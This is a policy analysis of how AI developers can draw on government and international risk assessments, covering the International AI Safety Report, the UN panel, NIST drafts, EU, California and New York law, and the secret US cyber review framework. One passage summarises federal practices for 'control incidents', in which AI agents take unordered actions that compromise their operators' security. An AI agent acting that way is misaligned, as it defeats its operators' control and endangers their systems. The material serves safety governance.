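According to the disclaimer in the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of any government, and had full discretion over the content. They describe the report as "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point. The International AI Safety Report has no such statement from its contributors, so a developer has better grounds for writing "the panel agreed" about the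 UN report than "the experts agreed" about the International AI Safety Report.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The chair | The General Assembly approves the members | The IPCC's elected scientific bureau, from nominations |
| Who has the last word on the text | The chair and writers | The members | Governments and authors together for the summary, authors for the chapters |
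| What governments have agreed to | Nominating advisers | The panel's mandate and membership | Every line of the summary |

The UN panel also has a more formal mandate than the International AI Safety Report. According to CADE, General Assembly resolution 79/325 gives it the task of assessing the science of AI without prescribing policy. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments where, according to the United Nations, the panel presents its findings each year. But a government's attendance does not mean it accepts the findings. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the EU's delegate stressing the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked mainly about adoption, economic growth and protecting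 liberty.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 is a first instalment. Brookings calls it the panel's first annual report, but the United Nations (2026) called it preliminary and announced the first comprehensive report for 2027. According to the summary on the UN's page, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The warning is serious, and the panel has a good claim to speak for scientists worldwide, but the warning is too general for a developer to use in choosing which tests to run.

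### What approval adds and what it costs

Governments that approve a report line by line find it hard to disown its findings. For example, a government that has agreed to a sentence about rising temperatures can't easily tell the next climate conference that the matter is still open. Suppose governments had approved, in the same way, a sentence stating that AI models can significantly help novices make a known biological weapon. An American company that left novices out of its threat model would then be contradicting its own government as well as a group of scientists. Outsiders could hold the company to that sentence much more easily than to anything in the four documents.

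Approval also takes a long time. The IPCC's sixth round of reports began in 2015 and ended in 2023. Bengio's team works far faster, but parts of its reports were out of date within months. The International AI Safety Report could adopt the approval session without the rest of the IPCC's long cycle, but even a few months of negotiation would be a serious delay when models improve this quickly.

The other drawback is that governments bargain over the wording. In 2014, some delegations objected to figures in an IPCC draft summary that grouped countries' emissions by national income. The final summary omitted the figures, but the longer report kept them. Governments would be at least as tempted to bargain over AI, because the most influential countries are home to the companies under discussion. In 2026, the United States could withhold its name from the International AI Safety Report but had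 no power over its wording. With IPCC-style approval, American or Chinese officials could have delayed the summary or pushed for weaker language.

For a developer looking for evidence, this is a bad trade. Test results show whether a model can troubleshoot virology procedures better than most experts, and a vote by governments would not make them more reliable. But deciding how many deaths make a harm severe enough for a threshold is a choice about how much risk the public should bear, and all four documents leave it open. It matters a great deal whether someone accountable to the public makes that choice.

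Climate policy separates assessing evidence from setting goals. The IPCC assesses the evidence, while the goal of limiting warming to well below 2°C comes from the Paris Agreement, which governments negotiated separately. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel could assess the evidence on AI without any government approving their wording. AI policy still lacks a counterpart to the temperature goal, and legislation is the most likely place to find one.

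### Whether any law gives these documents force

A document with little authority of its own would gain some if a law required developers to use it. The EU, California and New York have laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws mention outside standards or scientific advice, but the provisions discussed below don't name any of the four documents.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that EU authorities consider the Code adequate for this. Of the twelve developers that METR compared, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety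 and security. Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Naver and Magic are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that decline to sign are not exempt from the Act and have to show compliance in some other way.

The safety chapter contains the strongest duty to consider outside assessments in any of the three jurisdictions. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require each signatory to compile a list of systemic risks that its model could pose. In doing so, it must take into account:

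- information that does not depend on the particular model, which it can gather through literature reviews, incident databases and forecasts
- information about the model itself and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses
- relevant information from the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose

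A company that never consulted the International AI Safety Report would not clearly be in breach of the Code. The report would be an obvious source for a literature review, but the Code offers literature reviews as one method among several and lets the signatory decide how widely to search.

The final item on the list is stricter because signatories cannot choose their own sources. Its only example of an outside initiative is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. For a finding in Bengio's report to count under this item, the AI Office would have to endorse the report for this purpose or pass the finding on itself. The EU's adviser to the report works at the AI Office, but the EU did not endorse the report by nominating an adviser.

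The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) describes the Scientific Panel as a group set up under Article 68 of the AI Act to advise the AI Office and national authorities. Despite the similar names, it is separate from the UN panel and from the Expert Advisory Panel behind the International AI Safety Report. If the Scientific Panel publishes a warning about a risk, signatories have to take it into account, but they have no such explicit duty towards the better-known reports that Bengio leads.

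Taking information into account is also a weaker duty than following it. A signatory can read a warning, judge that it doesn't apply to its model, and carry on. It must still give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework, so the regulator can ask questions that the public cannot. The framework must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input, including from governments, affects decisions to develop or release a model, though, as with the Seoul commitments, a company can comply by saying it has no such process.

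The Code also leaves companies to set their own thresholds. Under the text quoted by METR, signatories must define measurable levels of systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. This is more demanding than NIST's reference to an organisation's own risk tolerances.

The International AI Safety Report may have influenced the Code through people who worked on both. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 report, was a vice-chair of the same group. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to both full editions of the report, chaired another. A signatory may therefore be following some of the report's reasoning without having read it, but the overlap gives the report no legal force.

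#### California's SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The clause does not list any standards that a developer has to adopt.

Probably none of the four documents is a "standard" in this sense. NIST AI 800-1 comes closest because the federal standards agency issued it, but a draft for comment is hard to call a national standard. The International AI Safety Report, the UK paper and the Homeland Security report assess evidence and risk rather than set standards. This clause may be why OpenAI's governance framework names NIST's finished AI Risk Management Framework and an ISO standard.

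The same section requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer promised there to follow NIST AI 800-1, it would probably turn voluntary federal advice into a commitment that California could enforce. The draft would gain this authority through the developer's own choice. That possibility gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep such documents out of the framework, or to mention them only as background.

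#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, the amendments brought it closer to California's law. Both laws require large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The laws still differ, so California's clause on standards may not apply word for word in New York. Developers can check New York's transparency requirements in section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

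The legislature's statement of intent suggests a different use for government assessments. It says that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". A published government warning makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen a harm. Even the UK discussion paper, which is not government policy, could be evidence that a harm was foreseeable, since the question would be whether the warning was available. But a statement of intent does not itself impose a duty, and the courts have not yet said how much it matters.

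According to Davis Polk, the Act also lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for reporting incidents. If the office approves voluntary federal guidance, following it could count as compliance in New York, but only for incident reporting.

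## Checking whether US federal guidance still stands

Two of the four documents, the Homeland Security report and NIST AI 800-1, began as tasks in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. A developer that cites either one needs to know how the revocation affected it and whether anyone in the government still maintains it.

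| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 21 June 2024 | The Department of Homeland Security publishes its report |
| July 2024 | The U.S. AI Safety Institute issues the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 |
| 15 January 2025 | The institute issues the second draft |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order |
| 15 March 2025 | Comments on the second draft close |
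| June 2025 | The institute becomes CAISI |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" |
| 24 November 2026 | The renamed center issues a new draft on measuring uplift |

### What revoking an order does

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Officials have to follow it while it is in force, and a later president can cancel it by signing another. Cancelling it ends the duties it created, so agencies no longer have to finish the work or meet the deadlines. It does not automatically withdraw or change documents the agencies have already published. A finished report still records the department's conclusions as of its date, and a draft keeps its draft status.

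An agency may also continue the work if it has other authority to do so. In his order, Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for developers of powerful models. But Congress had already told NIST to develop voluntary standards for AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so NIST could have finished AI 800-1 without any order. The same Act led to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST completed in January 2023, before Biden's order. Because the framework didn't depend on that order, it is a safer document for a company like OpenAI to name.

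Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. A document issued under Biden's order therefore kept its standing unless officials later decided otherwise.

The White House budget office made such a decision in April 2025, when it replaced two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI after Trump told it to revise them. The 2024 versions are therefore no longer current policy. There appears to be no comparable notice for AI 800-1 or the Homeland Security report. Both are still available, but no official is under orders to update them or answer for them. This matters more for AI 800-1 because it was unfinished.

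### How NIST AI 800-1 stalled

The second draft had a close legal connection to the revoked order, Executive Order 14110. NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, describes the draft as "responsive to" two of the order's provisions. The draft's title page names Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, who left office five days after its release.

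The consultation nevertheless continued. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the web page announcing the draft, still invited comments when NIST updated it on 4 February 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), an American think tank, sent its comments on 14 March, the day before the deadline and almost eight weeks after the revocation. NIST received comments from more than 70 experts on the first draft and published a second within six months. Nearly two years after the second draft, it appears to have published neither a third draft nor a final version.

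An entry on NIST's list of "current drafts" shows only that NIST has not removed it. In March 2026, the list included the second draft of AI 800-1, but it also included the first draft, which the second had replaced, and a 2021 draft on bias in AI that NIST had turned into a final publication in 2022.

The later announcements are better evidence. NIST's news page for the institute, which covers both its old and new names, lists the second draft and several later publications on testing, but no final version of AI 800-1 and no withdrawal. NIST's general news list from early December 2026 doesn't announce either one. AI 800-1 is therefore best described as a second public draft whose comment period has closed and which NIST has neither finished nor withdrawn. It is inaccurate to call it either "rescinded" or "NIST's guidance on misuse," which overstates its status.

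### What NIST has issued since

CAISI continued the AI 800 series, but with much narrower documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft covers tests that software can run and score, and gives practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff and said it expected to produce voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

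AI 800-3 is about statistics. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its probable accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. If a model answers 80% of 200 virology questions correctly, that figure is exact for those 200 questions. But a developer deciding whether the model could help an attacker wants to know how it would do on questions outside the set, and that estimate is less certain. AI 800-4 collects current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release.

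These publications would improve the measurements a company makes when it follows AI 800-1, but none of them replaces the rest of the draft, such as its advice on listing possible attackers, planning safeguards and deciding whether to release a model.

The newest document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), opened comments on another draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, so this draft isn't settled guidance either. AI 800-1 already had advice on uplift studies.

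The uplift draft may have replaced AI 800-1, judging by its number, 801. NIST (2026) also issued a draft on attacks against AI systems as SP 2400-102, and the earlier edition of that report was AI 100-2. If NIST is renumbering its AI documents on the same pattern, AI 800-1 would have become 801. However, NIST calls the uplift draft an initial public draft, and its subject is much narrower than that of AI 800-1. Unless NIST announces that one replaces the other, a developer planning an uplift study should start with the new draft and use AI 800-1 for the steps before and after the study.

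NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a finished document that the center helped produce, was published in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including technical controls, monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government. The three agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or security. An attack that a person directed the agent to carry out doesn't count. AI 800-1 leaves out accidents, so a developer could follow both documents with little overlap.

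### A change of vocabulary

The "SI" in these titles stands for "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* explains that the agency is changing its wording because of Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, but the government's term is much broader. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the federal medical research agency, takes its definition from the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. A federal document on the risks of "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary chatbots or even simpler software.

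Because of the new term, someone who searches for a successor to AI 800-1 using only "artificial intelligence" and "CAISI" could miss everything the center has published since the change.

### The Homeland Security report and its authors

Biden's order required the Department of Homeland Security to report on AI and CBRN threats. The department delivered the finished report in 2024, long before the order was revoked. A developer can still cite it for what the department concluded that year, but shouldn't present its recommendations as current policy.

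The people and offices connected with the report have changed more than its text. On the day of the revocation, the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of its advisory committees. These included the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, whose company executives, academics and public officials advised the department on AI in critical infrastructure. The administration's 2026 budget request then proposed closing the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which wrote the report, and moving its work to other parts of the department. A developer with a question about a passage would first have to find out who now handles the subject.

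The department still works on AI. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, is one of the three agencies behind the October practices. But those practices concern AI agents that escape their operators' control, and they don't update the 2024 findings on chemical and biological weapons.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

The U.S. AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its role changed. Under Biden, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the institute published "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms" to support the responsible design, development and use of advanced AI. In slides announcing the change, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research.

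NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's current remit under the name it had taken by October 2026. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses rival countries' models, looks for hidden backdoors in them, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes parts of the June 2025 remit that are almost identical, so the second change of name altered the center's job very little.

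The center's remit still allows it to write guidelines, but describes them as ways to measure and improve security. AI 800-1 also covers decisions about whether to release or delay a model. That probably helps explain why the narrower testing documents appeared and AI 800-1 stalled, although NIST has given no reason. The appendices of AI 800-1 cover chemical, biological and cyber misuse, which are all still within the center's remit.

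#### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had actually started the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days in. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that this happened after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that it had decided "to move in a different direction" while Burns was still in the process of joining.

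Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in office for less than a month, became acting head of the center. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. In a letter to the department on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the post was still empty.

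In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer, and the following month the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The testing agreements may still be in effect, but the removal shows that a federal web page cited in a system card may be gone by the time someone checks it.

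### The case for the new course, and against it

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI, he argued that the government had been holding companies back, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A week earlier, he had said he wanted a place where a company could have its model checked without being regulated.

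This criticism of AI 800-1 is a bit odd, because the draft was voluntary. But voluntary advice can become binding in practice, either because a developer promises to follow it under California's SB 53 or because courts and insurers come to treat it as the normal standard of care. An administration that wants few rules therefore has some reason to be wary of finishing even a voluntary document.

The emphasis on demonstrable risks is also practical. According to Transformer, CAISI has about $15 million this year. An office that small can do more good by testing whether a model finds software flaws than by studying every danger experts have imagined. But some of the worst dangers, including loss of control, may be hard to demonstrate before they happen.

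The administration's critics mostly accept that the center's technical work is good, but Transformer complains that the rest of the government can ignore it. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it and Anthropic's Fable, but presidential advisers and business leaders had far more influence on the decision. The episode also weakens Lutnick's argument, because the government intervened forcefully against a company's models without published criteria that the company could have tested against beforehand.

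Transformer compares CAISI unfavourably with UK AISI, which has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI could have reported its findings privately, which weakens this evidence, but outsiders can use only published findings.

Khanna argued that Chinese models were advancing quickly and that it was dangerous to leave the center without a permanent director while it refused to publish its findings on how those models manipulate content. He wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but Axios reported that Fall had resigned. His argument is awkward for the administration because it gave the center the job of assessing rival countries' models, among others.

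MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the 2025 change more favourably, as the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. This has proved partly right. The center still issues drafts for comment, and two people familiar with it told Transformer that it still tests and studies frontier models as it did under Biden.

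The instability matters more to a developer choosing a baseline than the political argument does. The center has had three names since 2023, and its duties are not written into law, so the next administration could change them again. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that a House committee considered in June 2026, would write those duties into law and raise the center's funding to $20 million. A change of president would then be less likely to affect the center's guidance, although the center could still leave a draft unfinished.

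### A checklist for citing the document

These steps apply to any US document written under an order that a president has since revoked.

1. **Find the order and the date it ended.** The Federal Register notice usually identifies the order and the section, even when the agency's own announcement doesn't.
2. **Establish whether the document was finished by then.** Cite a finished report as what the agency concluded at the time. Cite a draft as a draft, with its number and date.
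3. **Look for a replacement or a withdrawal.** Search under every name the agency has had, with both "AI" and "SI", and in both numbering series. A place on a list of current drafts proves very little.
4. **Name the body that wrote it.** For AI 800-1 that is the U.S. AI Safety Institute. CAISSI inherited the draft but has not reissued it.
5. **Keep a copy.** Save the file and record its permanent identifier, because the page it came from may disappear.
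6. **Give a present reason for using it.** The order no longer supplies one. A developer might write that the draft's attacker profiles are still the most detailed that the government has published.

A citation that follows these steps might read: "NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025. Voluntary guidelines written by the U.S. AI Safety Institute under Executive Order 14110 (revoked 20 January 2025). No final version found as of December 2026."

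## Working from public summaries when the findings are secret

Even a current, accurately cited document can leave out the evidence a developer most needs. Governments don't publish everything they know about weapons programmes and hacking groups, and a public document may only summarise the secret findings. A developer that uses such a summary as its baseline relies partly on findings it can't read.

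### Why governments withhold detail

One reason governments keep findings secret is to protect sources. If a government reports that a particular group has asked a chatbot about nerve agents, the group may realise that it has an informer or that someone is reading its messages. Secrecy also protects methods. An intelligence agency's hacking tests show which attacks it knows how to carry out, and perhaps which software flaws it has found and kept to itself.

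Published details can also help attackers. A government can't easily use a public report to tell developers about the bottleneck in a threat model without also informing attackers, who would want to know about it just as much.

Officials may also withhold a document for reasons that have less to do with security. It may contain a company's commercial secrets, they may still be arguing about it, or publishing it may be awkward. An outsider usually can't tell which reason applies.

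A public summary can omit most of the useful detail in a secret assessment. Suppose an assessment finds that a named group with two trained chemists has failed three times at the same stage of production, and that a current AI model gives correct advice on that stage in seven attempts out of ten. The analysts have only moderate confidence in the account of the group because it comes from a single informant. The public summary might read: "AI could help non-state actors overcome technical barriers to chemical weapons." This is true, but it leaves out the actor, the production stage, the model's success rate and the analysts' level of confidence. A developer could start designing a test immediately from the full assessment, but would have to guess at nearly everything if it had only the summary.

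A vague sentence is also hard to weigh, because the wording could be the same whether the evidence behind it is thin or is alarming and secret.

### The intelligence behind the UK papers

In October 2023, the UK government published a report on frontier AI made up of three papers. The press release said the report drew on intelligence assessments, but its descriptions of the individual papers mention intelligence only for Annex B, the short paper on generative AI to 2025. The officials who wrote the other two papers may have known what the intelligence contained, and it may have influenced their choice of subjects. Still, a developer has no grounds for citing the discussion paper's page on biological weapons as a finding of British intelligence.

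Even in Annex B, the judgements are mostly too broad for a reader to work out which of them depend on secret sources.

| Detail | What Annex B provides | What a reader cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Broad categories, such as criminals and terrorists | Whether any particular group had tried to use AI, and how far it got |
| Steps | Kinds of barrier: components, equipment and tacit knowledge | Which barrier was falling fastest, and for whom |
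| Numbers | Probability ranges, mostly for broad trends | How many cases the analysts had seen |
| Confidence | How likely the analysts thought something was | How good their information was |

The last row is easy to overlook because readers can mistake Annex B's numerical probability scale for a statement of confidence. Two people may both put a coin's chance of heads at 50% when only one of them has examined the coin and has evidence for that figure. When the UK government judged fully automated hacking by 2025 unlikely, its analysts could have been relying on reports from inside a criminal group or on public papers.

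A public summary can still be informative when the evidence behind it is secret. Officials with access to intelligence stated publicly that physical supply chains would "almost certainly" remain an obstacle to sophisticated terrorist attacks. They would have been unlikely to write that if their secret sources had contradicted it. A developer could reasonably use this judgement as one argument for testing cyber capabilities first, provided the developer said that the judgement dated from 2023 and that the evidence was not public.

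### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

In the British case, the public got a short version of a partly secret assessment. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the public has received little beyond the order itself. This matters for anyone seeking a baseline because the order calls for a government threshold for a dangerous capability, which none of the four documents contains.

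Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to do two things. The War Department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems.

The first task was to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn how its model performed but not what the test tasks were or how close the model came to the threshold.

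The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The phrase literally refers to setting the threshold, but presumably also covers deciding which models have reached it.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners. Press reports often leave this out, which makes the review sound like the last step before public launch. A company could spend a month with the government and several more weeks with trusted partners before anyone else saw the model.

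The order states that section 3 does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that disagreed with a designation could not rely on it in court.

The threshold has limited value as a baseline, even for a company that knows what it is. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that falls below it could still help someone make a biological weapon. Reaching the threshold leads only to an invitation to share the model, not to safeguards or a delay.

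### What is known about the framework

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and did not publish it. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters it was complete but wouldn't describe its contents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit, quotes the official as saying that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

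The next day, White House staff went through it with selected companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present and reports that the companies agreed to the arrangement. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only companies taking part in the process would receive the details. Other companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess the details.

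Sources described some of the framework's contents to Axios. They said it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. It leaves out open models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Officials from several parts of the administration review covered models. The government wanted models as close to their public release as possible, to be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

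"State-of-the-art" would be a poor capability threshold even with a clear definition, because it depends on what other models can do. A model that was state-of-the-art in June may be well behind by December without becoming any less dangerous. The classified benchmarks may correct for this by measuring ability directly, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

Leaked summaries have the same weaknesses as official ones. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop using the model. That would be a major restriction, since companies often use their models internally before release. But the order requires protection against "insider risk" when the government has access, so the sentence could equally refer to government employees. It isn't clear from the published accounts which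 reading is right.

Officials have disclosed little since then. In late August, the NSA's deputy director told an audience that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

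### The lawsuit and the refusal

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. Two weeks later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages, which he thought revealed the framework only "very partly".

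Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearing house for software flaws. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

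The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes in detail. There are 30 records with 60 pages in total:

- **The framework:** seven pages, dated 31 July.
- **A draft of the executive order:** seven pages, dated 24 May. The government cites this as its record on legal authority.
- **Messages to AI companies:** 28 records from 25 June to 17 September, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists.

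Even this bare list supports some inferences. The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed threat models, so it is probably mostly procedure. The messages began more than a month before the framework was finished, which fits Protect Democracy's allegation that OpenAI agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Because the names came from customer lists, the companies seem to have had a large part in deciding who got early access.

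According to the index, the government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Act, which covers only properly classified information. But in August, an official had described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. No court appears to have ruled on whether the exemption applies, and the framework appears to remain unpublished as of early December 2026.

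### The halt to CAISI's reports

The administration also cut off an existing source of public findings. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the new order into effect. CAISI's remit had already shifted towards national security testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

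CAISI's reports were unusual among government documents because they gave results for named models. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. A developer could compare its own results with such a report, but not with a general warning about AI and hacking.

NIST continues to publish on how to measure AI, and in July it launched a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Better methods help a developer run its own tests, but they don't replace a government's findings about what a particular model can do.

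The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected to the halt in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He thought the NSA's expertise justified its role, but he wanted it to work with CAISI, and he wanted CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". He also read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers, which would give the agency control over both the threshold and what companies learn.

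### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks themselves secret. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score would no longer mean much. A developer that knew the threshold could also adjust a model to fall just below it. Foreign intelligence services would learn what level of skill the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps how it attacks computer systems.

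Confidentiality also makes companies more candid. They are lending the government unreleased models and may be describing weaknesses they haven't fixed. Since participation is voluntary, a company that expected those weaknesses to be made public would probably share less. The list of trusted partners is also sensitive, because it would show thieves which organisations could use an unreleased model that is very good at hacking.

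The case for openness is mainly about accountability. Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen, that a company outside the process can't find out why, and that safety researchers can't tell whether the government's review looks for the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. It contrasts this with OpenAI, which published a 37-page technical report on the breach about six weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of what the agents had done. The comparison shows that an organisation can publish a lot about a serious security failure. It is a weaker argument for publishing the benchmarks, because publishing a test, unlike reporting on a past attack, could spoil it for officials who want to use it again.

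Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Nolan reports that smaller companies and makers of open models fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Being left out of the process also spares these developers the review, so it isn't obvious that they lose overall, but they can't judge that without seeing the terms.

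After what happened to Anthropic in June, a company would hesitate to decline even a voluntary review. On 12 June, according to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

People who disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, warned of a loss of public trust. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right supported the letter.

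Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms, the names of the participants and the criteria for access. It says it does not want the classified benchmarks or the thresholds. The arguments for hiding test questions don't apply to most of what it wants, and the government's position is weakest on the seven pages of apparently procedural text that its own official called unclassified. But even a complete victory in court would change little for a developer looking for a baseline, because the benchmarks and thresholds it could have used would still be secret.

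### What a developer with access can publish

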